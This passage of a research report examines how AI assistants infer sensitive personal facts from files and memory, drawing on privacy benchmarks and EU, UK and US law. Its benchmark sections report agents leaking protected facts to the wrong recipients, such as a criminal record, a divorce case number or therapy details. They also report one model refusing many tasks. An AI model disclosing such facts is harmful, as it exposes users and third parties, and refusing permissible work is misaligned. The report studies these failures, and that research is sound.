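- If someone has to look inside, FIDES can pass the text to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. Asked whether the user is free on Tuesday at 14:00, it can reply only yes or no. The rules can then allow that one word to reach the manager.
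- *APPA* opens a separate branch of the conversation for the confidential reading. The branch starts with the main conversation's label, and its result has to pass a check before it can return.

Small answers can still add up. A manager's assistant that asks about every Tuesday for three months will find the pattern.

Directory listings also need labels, but it is not obvious which ones. If a listing has no restrictions, the assistant can send the folder name "Oncology" to anyone. If a listing takes the strictest label of any folder it mentions, the first one the assistant reads may stop it from sending anything to anyone. Labeling each line separately may be the best option, but once a model reads the lines together, its output can draw on any of them.

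#### Can a label follow a conclusion?

Labels that restrict the use of a file can also cover what an assistant infers from it, but only crudely. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that one can currently only assume that a model's output carries all the labels of its input. So if the assistant concludes from a therapy invoice and a calendar that the user is in treatment, the conclusion gets the restrictions of both. Those restrictions carry over to later sessions only if the assistant stores the labels with its note of the conclusion.

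Information-flow control fails when every source is harmless. For example, the parking receipt, the pharmacy bill and the blocked-out afternoon might all be in a work expenses folder or the work calendar, with the label {user, manager}. The conclusion that the user is having treatment every three weeks gets the same label, because labels come from the sources and none of them contains the sensitive part. The email to the manager therefore goes through. Lahjouji and Colaco rate information-flow control as the only safeguard in their survey that covers both combined records and inference across a session. That seems right when at least one of the records has a strict label, but too generous when none does.

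Two proposals would make labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. An email about lunch would then score close to zero for health, even if the assistant had just read an invoice. FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks which protected records could have influenced an outgoing message, then gives the message and those records to a separate model that outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model compares meanings, so it can catch a paraphrase or a coded reference that a search for exact words would miss.

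Neither proposal helps if nobody has marked the receipts as protected. A rule about subjects, such as "nothing about the user's health goes to the manager", would cover the conclusion whatever its sources. But a model would then have to decide which messages are about health, and it might well approve one saying that the user is away every third Thursday afternoon.

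## Tests of whether assistants keep personal facts in their place

An assistant that reads someone's files will learn personal facts from them, even with safeguards in place. It can still keep those facts out of messages to people who don't need them, and researchers have built tests of whether it does. The tests described here mostly concern facts written in emails, documents and saved memories. None measures what an assistant discloses after seeing only the files' names, folders and dates.

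### A meeting request and a physio appointment

These tests usually apply contextual integrity, so they check whether a fact is appropriate to share with a particular recipient, not whether it is secret. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) write each test in *AgentCIScope* as a "contract" that lists the task, the people involved, the applications the agent can use, the facts it may pass on, and the protected facts, with the people who should not receive them.

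Here is an invented contract for the owner of the physiotherapy recordings:

- Task: Dana, the user's manager, has proposed a meeting on Tuesday at 10:30. The user asks the assistant to check the calendar and files and reply with a time that works.
- Material: the calendar has a physiotherapy session on Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00 and nothing on Wednesday. A letter from the clinic describes a back injury.
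- Recipient: Dana.
- Norm: the reply must say that the user is unavailable on Tuesday at 10:30 and suggest Wednesday. It must not mention the physiotherapy, the clinic or the injury.

The agent receives the task and the material but not the norm. A second language model, called the judge, then marks whether the reply is useful, meaning that it contains everything the task needs, and whether it leaks any protected fact.

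| Possible reply to Dana | Useful | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| I'm unavailable on Tuesday at 10:30. Could we meet on Wednesday? | Yes | No |
| I have physio on Tuesday at 10:30. Could we meet on Wednesday? | Yes | Yes |
| I have physio on Tuesday at 10:30. | No | Yes |
| No reply, because the assistant refuses the task | No | No |
| I'm unavailable on Tuesday at 10:30, and my back will be sore afterwards. Could we meet on Wednesday? | Yes | Depends on the judge |

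A test needs both marks because an assistant that refuses everything never leaks. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, correct for refusals by dividing the leakage rate, L, by the share of tasks the agent attempted, where R is the refusal rate:

```
leakage among attempted tasks  =  L / (1 − R)
```

In the test, GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9% of them. It therefore leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted (0.188 / 0.581).

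The last reply in the table never mentions physiotherapy, but Dana could still guess it. Most of the tests below score only stated facts, so they may pass a reply like this.

### From single replies to saved memories

PrivacyLens (Shao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind. According to Guo and colleagues, it expands privacy norms into short stories and then into invented records of an agent at work. It asks models questions about privacy and has them take a single action. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that a model's answers to such questions poorly predict how it behaves as an agent. For example, a model may correctly answer that a manager doesn't need to know about an employee's therapy, then mention the therapy in an email to that manager.

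*AgentDAM* (2025) moved the test to working copies of websites. An agent receives an instruction and some user data, then acts on a page step by step, and an evaluator checks each action for leaks. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), AgentDAM counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. That makes scoring simple, but a test scored this way can't show whether an agent would tell an insurer something it keeps from a manager.

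*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with persistent memory share only the personal facts that suit a task. It used ten invented people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. Models wrote messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. For a typical task, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 were inappropriate to share.

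| Model (2025) | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column counts a fact as leaked if it appeared in even one unsuitable message, with five attempts at every task. This is a demanding measure. If a model has a probability p of leaking a fact in any one message, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is:

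```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each message independently has a 5% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 23% after five messages and 87% after forty. GPT-5's leaks built up similarly, from 0.1% of the facts after one task to 9.6% after forty, with one attempt per task. Trying an assistant once and seeing no leak is therefore little evidence of what it will disclose over a year.

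The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed, along with some it didn't. In other messages, models gave an employer's benefits office a divorce case number and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

CIMemories counts a fact as revealed only if the message states its entire value, and its judge must ignore anything merely implied. The reply about a sore back would not count as a leak, so the true leakage is probably higher than these figures.

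### Agents that use several applications

Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents in a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list, maps, a shop and a code editor. Each of the 117 scenarios had a list of items to share and a list to withhold. On average, the agents produced a useful reply in 68.8% of scenarios and leaked items they should have withheld in 67.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful, at 96.6%, but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 was useful in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can be useful without leaking often.

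For those figures, the agents read the applications' contents as text. Goel and Gurevych also had two of them work through the screen. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague, Nora, the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. It sent all twelve, including ones about a vet, a plumber and a dry-cleaner. The instruction was ambiguous, and some people would have done the same. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it finished a message, but 14 runs are too few for a precise rate.

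The test by Guo and colleagues, from October 2026, is larger and uses nearly current models. It has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiter asks for a short email telling a hiring manager how each candidate is doing. An agent using GPT-6 Astra found a background-check note about one applicant's criminal record and put it in the email.

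| Model and the software running it | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
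| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The software around the model clearly matters, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 11 percentage points fewer tasks in Claude Code than in OpenClaw.

These rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to make agents more likely to reveal too much, for example by asking for a document that is self-contained or that quotes its sources exactly. Goel and Gurevych likewise searched for scenarios that made other models leak. *CI-Work* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. It also found that agents that passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more.

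Agents leaked some kinds of fact far more often than others. Averaged over the 12 agents Guo and colleagues tested, the leakage rate was 17.1% for credit card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents seem to recognise a secret by its form, such as a long number, but a routine or a fact like "away every Tuesday morning" has no such form. Agents leaked what they had read in the calendar more often than what they had read in any other application.

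### Facts that no record states

Two of the 2026 tests score inferred facts. PrivacyPeek, the test by Zhang and colleagues, mainly measures what agents read, on the view that an agent has already overstepped if it opens something the task doesn't need. In one case, the user asks for `scholarship_report.docx`, and a spreadsheet in the same place, `scholarship_report.xlsx`, mentions psychiatric treatment. Other cases check whether an agent opens unrelated files with sensitive names, or requests a whole patient record when it needs two laboratory results.

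Across 1,182 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took in unnecessary personal information 48.2% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 20.6% of the time. Agents that completed more tasks generally read more than they needed, though GPT-5.1 was an exception. For files marked confidential, only opening the file counts as a violation, not seeing its name or other metadata. An assistant could therefore infer from a folder name that someone has cancer and still get a perfect score on those cases.

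One of PrivacyPeek's seven categories concerns inference, such as when an agent retrieves a list of someone's purchases that the task doesn't require, and the list suggests a pregnancy. After the task, the researchers switch off the agent's tools and ask it about the sensitive fact. On average, agents disclosed the inferred fact in 53.3% of these cases, the highest rate of any category. Because the researchers asked directly, this shows that the agents could make the inference but doesn't show whether they would mention it unprompted.

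In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents mention inferences unprompted. Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases in which no single conversation contains the sensitive fact. In their introductory example, a user gives the date of an appointment in one session and a programme code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. Later the user asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list for the appointment, and the agent may mention the counselling.

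The researchers checked that each case required combining information from several sessions. Three language models had to reject the conclusion when they saw any one session alone, and at least two had to reach it from the full history. The researchers then ran the histories through six memory systems and had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, do the later task three times. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

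The rate was between 5.9% and 13.9% for the six memory systems, 22.9% when the model saw the full history, and zero when it saw none. These figures probably understate the problem, because the model was told not to volunteer private facts, and an answer that mentioned counselling on a certain date but omitted the clinic did not count. But the models tested had at most 31 billion parameters, and larger ones might reveal less.

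MemJoin also shows that many disclosures depend on links between records. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced names and codes that appeared in several records with a different label each time, leaving the service, place and date visible. With the full history, the disclosure rate fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. Replacing a folder name with the same code everywhere, as in the altered listing of physiotherapy recordings, keeps these links. Changing the code each time would break them, but the assistant would then struggle to find related files.

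### Instructions, filters and training

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be discreet. The table shows leakage before and after researchers did so. Each test defines leakage differently, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test and model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Gurevych, average of three models | 51.7% | 16.2% | 63.2% | 86.3% |
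| PrivacyPeek, GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 11.8% | – | – |
| PrivacyPeek, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 36.5% | – | – |
| MemJoin, memory system A-Mem | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| MemJoin, memory system MemGPT | 11.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 20.9% |

In the first row, the agent had to name the recipient and list what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. For the meeting request, it would have to note that Dana is a manager and needs only a time. This instruction worked much better than those in CIMemories, where asking GPT-5 to share less also made it leave out necessary facts. The reason is unclear. Part of the gain in usefulness may come from GPT-5.4, one of the three models, which refused many tasks without the instruction.

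Instructions were least effective against inferred facts with A-Mem, where their effect was small enough to be due to chance. A model can't easily follow a rule against mentioning a sensitive fact if it doesn't detect that it has inferred one.

Confidentiality labels on the files themselves did not reliably reduce disclosure either. In PrivacyPeek, five of the ten agents disclosed more when the sensitive material carried a confidentiality warning than when it did not, and three disclosed less. The test used different cases with and without warnings, so the warnings may not have caused these differences.

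A second model can also check each message before the assistant sends it. In MemJoin, such a filter cut disclosures with A-Mem from 13.9% to zero without reducing task completion. Goel and Gurevych's filter cut leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but usefulness fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because it deleted necessary items too. Only the MemJoin filter had information about what each task permitted. A filter for real email would need someone to supply that information for each message.

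Training can reduce the number of personal facts a model leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method called SelfCI and tests it on CIMemories with Qwen3-4B, a small model. After 48 tasks, the original model had leaked about 26% of the facts at least once. An earlier training method reduced this to 21%, and SelfCI kept it below 5%. Yang and colleagues tested a different model, which other researchers had trained for contextual integrity. It disclosed fewer inferred facts than the version without that training, but it still disclosed some, and it completed fewer of the tasks that depended on remembered content.

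Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model trained further to be helpful may start adding remembered details where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that retrains a discreet model for its own work would therefore need to test it again.

### Who decides what is appropriate?

The main objection to these tests is that researchers choose the norms, and people disagree about them. Many employees would be happy to tell a manager about a physio appointment. If the user in the example has already told Dana about the back injury, a reply that mentions physio may be friendly rather than indiscreet.

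The researchers respond first by scoring only clear cases. For CIMemories, GPT-5 labelled every fact for every task while playing three characters taken from old privacy surveys: a "fundamentalist" who distrusts organisations, a "pragmatist" who weighs costs and benefits, and someone "unconcerned". A label counted only if all three agreed. Guo and colleagues used the same three characters and had another model check that a privacy law or regulation prohibited the disclosure. Such a test might well leave out the physio appointment but would include a criminal record.

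This makes the remaining labels more credible, although three roles played by one model are less independent than three people. It also leaves out the borderline cases where users most want an assistant to use judgement.

Guo and colleagues checked some of their labels with a human annotator, who agreed with the labels on 94.3% of 157 protected facts. One disagreement was about personal preferences, some of which the annotator thought would be useful for hotel staff to know. Agents leaked preferences more than any other kind of fact, so many people may welcome some of those leaks.

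Even so, disputed labels can't explain the large differences between agents. The test has 2,771 protected facts in 936 tasks. If 5.7% of the facts were mislabeled, each in a different task, about 17% of tasks would be affected, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.8 Flash is 62 percentage points.

Goel and Gurevych accept that norms vary between cultures, organisations and users, and recommend adapting the scenarios to the people who will use the assistant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a workplace, the person responsible for a task should set its limits with a privacy reviewer or other expert. Someone using an assistant at home has no privacy reviewer, so they would have to state their own preferences or correct the assistant when it gets them wrong.

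### Several sources, many messages

Until recently, few researchers worked on these problems. In October 2025, Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% concerned either models memorising their training data or ways to protect conversations from exposure. Less than 8% concerned leaks by agents, the inference of personal attributes or the gathering of scattered facts. This is partly because capable agents did not exist for most of that decade. Several of the tests described here are newer than the count.

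The tests also tend to examine one source of data at a time. Lahjouji and Colaco compared 13 families of benchmarks in June 2026 and found none that followed an agent through databases, documents, tools, memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy. An agent could pass a separate test for each of these and still read a value from a database, save it to memory and later forward it to another agent.

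Newer tests fill parts of this gap. The agents in AgentCIScope move information between applications, but each task is separate. MemJoin follows facts from one session to the next, but its agents answer from memory and don't search a person's files. PrivacyFlow notes that another 2026 benchmark, PiSAs, also tests each task separately and doesn't measure leakage between tasks.

Scoring each message separately also misses what several replies reveal together. If Dana proposes ten Tuesday mornings over three months and each time learns only that the user is unavailable, all ten replies pass, but Dana can see the routine. To catch this, a test would have to score what Dana could infer from all the replies together, and its norms would have to cover how much of a routine a manager may learn.

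## How the law treats inferred personal facts

Privacy law in the European Union and California often covers inferences about people as well as the data behind them. The law is less clear about who is responsible for an inference, what a user allows by clicking a permission prompt, and what legal options a relative mentioned in the files has. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an inference from a file listing, so the answers below apply general rules to a new case.

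### When an inference is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information doesn't have to come from that person, or be true. In the 2017 case Nowak, brought by a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition includes opinions and assessments about someone. An assistant's note that a user sees a physiotherapist on Tuesdays is therefore personal data, even if the assistant inferred it from dates in the user's files and got it wrong.

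Inferring a personal fact may also be profiling. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour, location or movements. An assistant evaluates a folder's owner in this sense when it uses twelve file dates to work out where they are on Tuesdays, but not when it lists the folder to find a tax return.

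Profiling is legal, but two principles in Article 5 limit it. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specific purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires it to use only the data those purposes require. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, but asking the organiser about that one person would use less data. Similarly, an assistant looking for a tax return rarely needs the dates of every file in the "Health" folder.

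Stricter rules apply when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. An assistant's choice of meeting time would not fall under these rules, but its conclusion about someone's health might if an insurer relied on it to refuse cover.

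### Facts that data reveal indirectly

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 bans their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

Case C-184/20 concerned data that revealed a sensitive fact only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. In August 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

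In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. So a company can't avoid the rules by pointing out that the owner of an "Oncology" folder may be a carer.

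A note about weekly physiotherapy would almost certainly be health data, because the GDPR's definition includes information about health care that reveals someone's state of health. If the assistant saw only codes and dates, a note that the user is busy on Tuesdays at eleven would normally be ordinary personal data.

The law is less clear on whether a file listing is sensitive before anyone has drawn a conclusion from it. In C-184/20, the court treated data as sensitive because readers could deduce sensitive facts from it. Applied literally, that rule would make most personal disks sensitive, and a provider might need explicit consent just to sort a folder. Under a narrower rule, a company could store very revealing data and avoid the restrictions by never writing the conclusion down. Under either rule, better models make the category larger because they can deduce sensitive facts from more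 kinds of data.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its courts may take the 2022 ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A leaked early draft would have limited special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that idea before publishing the proposal.

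The Digital Omnibus proposed a narrower definition of personal data. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes a test under which data could be personal for one company but not for another that can't identify the person. A provider can usually identify its own user, so the user's profile would remain personal data. A mother who appears in the files only as "Mum" might have lost protection.

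The EU's data protection authorities opposed the Digital Omnibus proposal to change the GDPR's definition of personal data, arguing that the definition should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The member states' first draft removed that change, along with changes to the rules on automated decisions (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

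Another part of the proposal, which could matter more for assistants, would create an exception for sensitive data that turn up incidentally when a company develops or operates an AI system. The exception might cover an assistant that came across a hospital letter while looking for a tax return. The regulators wanted its scope clarified, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the member states' position creates "massive loopholes for AI".

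The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so none of these amendments has changed the rules yet.

### California and Washington

California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. A 2024 amendment confirmed that personal information can exist as metadata or in an AI system that can output it. The law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $26 million.

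In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that people can see inferences a business itself made about them, if the business drew the inferences from the kinds of information the state's privacy law lists and used them to create a profile. This applies whether the underlying facts came from the person, another company or public records. The business must disclose the inference but doesn't have to reveal a trade secret such as its algorithm.

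The opinion also gives an example of an inference that a business need not disclose: a full postal code that it works out only to make a delivery. By the same reasoning, a business might not have to disclose a conclusion that its assistant uses once and discards, but it probably has to disclose one that the assistant saves in a memory about the user.

California's newer rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must notify people, explain how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. But the rules cover only technology that fully or largely replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending, education and health care, so they don't apply to most of what a personal assistant does.

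Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide what the customer requested. A company would have trouble qualifying for that exception if its assistant inferred a clinic visit while looking for a customer's tax return.

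### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has addressed inference most directly. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on AI agents, warns that agents can rapidly infer new personal information and that this may be profiling. An agent may infer sensitive facts even when its task has nothing to do with them. Organisations should check in advance whether this can happen. If it can, they must either have a legal basis and an Article 9 exception and tell people about it, or restrict what the system can infer.

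The chapter also rejects giving agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can open, and perhaps to add more as it proves reliable. Others favoured broad access from the start, because an agent with more context performs better. The ICO accepts that agents need data but expects organisations to justify each kind of access. However, the ICO's *Next steps* describes the report as early thinking, not guidance.

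Firmer rules may follow from the ICO's October 2026 request to companies for evidence about AI agents, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, including on how companies keep users' sessions apart and how they show people what an agent did and with whose data. Only three concern fairness and purpose limitation, the principles most relevant to unexpected inference.

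The ICO addressed inference again in November in a report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The report notes that systems may combine conversations and behaviour to infer things a person never provided "and wouldn't reasonably expect the system to infer". It concludes that AI agents create no new legal requirements for advertisers, though they may change how organisations have to apply existing ones.

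The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, has concentrated on broader questions and does not appear to have published guidelines specifically about agents. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the board promises joint guidelines with the Commission in 2026 on how the EU's AI Act fits with data protection law.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU, published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* on 4 December 2026. According to the statement, several unnamed companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach, but have now agreed not to. The Commission also warns that the other people in a conversation probably don't know an agent is involved. The commitments cover only training,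 so a company could keep them and still let its assistant read a message, infer an illness and save the conclusion.

### A weekly clinic visit in an assistant's memory

Suppose a man in Dublin asks an assistant that runs on its provider's servers to find his tax return. While listing his files, the assistant notices physiotherapy recordings and saves a note about a clinic he never mentioned: "User goes to a physio clinic on Tuesday mornings."

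#### Who is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. It exempts people who use data for a "purely personal or household activity", so the man has no duties when he organises his own files. According to the law's introductory text, the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activities. The provider is probably the controller for the note if it designed the memory, decided what kinds of facts to save and runs the memory for its customers. It might argue that it only follows the man's instructions, but he didn't instruct it to remember his appointments.

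If an employer chooses the assistant for its own purposes, the employer is normally the controller. The provider is then a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, according to the AEPD. A provider that also used the data for its own purposes, such as training, would need a legal basis for that.

The household exemption has limits for individuals too. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that it did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who published information about colleagues on a public website. In 2014 the court held that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. It also does not cover a freelancer whose AI assistant searches clients' files, because the activity is professional.

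If the man ran the model entirely on his own laptop, the provider would receive no data and he would be exempt, so the GDPR might place no duties on anyone, even though the inference would be the same. The AEPD's guidance does not cover home use, but it notes that such use may still raise compliance questions.

#### Whether access to files covers the inference

Clicking "Allow" on a folder gives software technical access to it. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and for health data it must be explicit. If the prompt mentions only files, the user doesn't learn what the assistant might infer from them, so his click would be weak evidence that he consented to a note about his health.

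Needing to read files to deliver the service the user signed up for can justify a provider's use of ordinary personal data, but Article 9 has no general exception for performing a contract. For a note about health, explicit consent is the most likely basis. The ICO warns that this consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a real choice, such as a service that still works adequately without the sensitive data. A separate switch for health-related memories, off by default, would come closer to meeting this standard than one switch for all files.

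A broad stated purpose, such as "to personalise your experience", doesn't solve the problem. The ICO warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do. Remembering the clinic could be compatible with a request to organise the man's calendar, but it is hard to connect with a request to find a tax return.

#### Whether the user can see and delete it

The man can ask the provider for a copy of the note, along with information about its purpose, its source and how long the provider will keep it. The AEPD expects developers to design an agent's memory and logs so that people can see, correct and erase their data. Here is how his main rights compare with those of a user in California:

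| Right | Under the GDPR | In California |
|---|---|---|
| See the note | Yes | Yes, if the company uses it in a profile |
| Correct it | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| Delete it | Usually, for example after withdrawing consent | Uncertain |

California's deletion right may not cover this note, because the right applies to information that a business collected from the person, and the assistant produced the note itself. The deletion right in Washington's health law covers health data about the person from any source, so it doesn't have this gap.

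Correction works best for clear errors. UK law, as cited by the ICO, defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". If the man is a physiotherapist, not a patient, a note that he is having treatment is wrong. A note that he has a 60% chance of being a patient is harder to challenge, because it could be a fair estimate even if he isn't a patient.

These rights help him only if he thinks to ask about the note, and even after he deletes it, the assistant could infer the same fact again.

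#### What a relative can do

If the recordings are of his mother's appointments and the note names her, she has her own rights against the provider. Her son can't give explicit consent on her behalf merely because the files are on his laptop. In principle, the provider must also tell her that it holds data about her, unless an exception applies, such as when finding her would take disproportionate effort.

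She would find these rights hard to use. She probably doesn't know which assistant her son uses. If the provider can't identify her from "Mum", it doesn't have to collect more data to handle her request, though she can supply details that identify her. The provider also has to consider whether giving her a copy would expose her son's private information. It would be easiest for her to ask her son to delete the note, but she can only do that if she knows about it.

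### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that these protections are too weak. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people can ask what a company has concluded about them but have few ways to challenge the reasoning. Wachter and Mittelstadt trace this partly to earlier rulings in which the Court of Justice treated data protection law as a way to check how organisations handle data, not whether their assessments are right.

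They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain:

- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from these data
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

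The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The two main examples in the invented listing would fail for different reasons. Ten Tuesdays out of twelve are strong statistical evidence of a routine, but the routine is irrelevant to finding a tax return. Cancer would be relevant to a travel insurance form, but nobody has measured how often an "Oncology" folder belongs to a patient, so a provider could not show the inference is reliable. The GDPR's purpose rules may already cover the first problem. The proposal would add most in the second case because it would require evidence before the assistant acts.

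Since 2019, the Court of Justice has widened protection for facts that are revealed indirectly and applied the rules on automated decisions to some scores. In 2025 it also held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision. These rulings fill part of the gap, but they don't require a company to prove in advance that an ordinary inference is sound.

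Another objection is that the provider of a general-purpose assistant could not, in practice, justify every inference in advance. A credit agency can test and justify its method once because it calculates the same kind of score for millions of people, but an assistant may draw thousands of different conclusions from one disk, many of which its developer never anticipated. The provider could instead justify categories of inference, or ban the assistant from saving any conclusion about health that the user hasn't confirmed.

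Testing reliability also intrudes on privacy, because researchers would need file listings and health information from many people to find out how often an "Oncology" folder means its owner is a patient. "Reasonable" is a vague standard that regulators and courts would have to define, probably over many years. Companies may resist disclosing their methods on the grounds that they are trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge.
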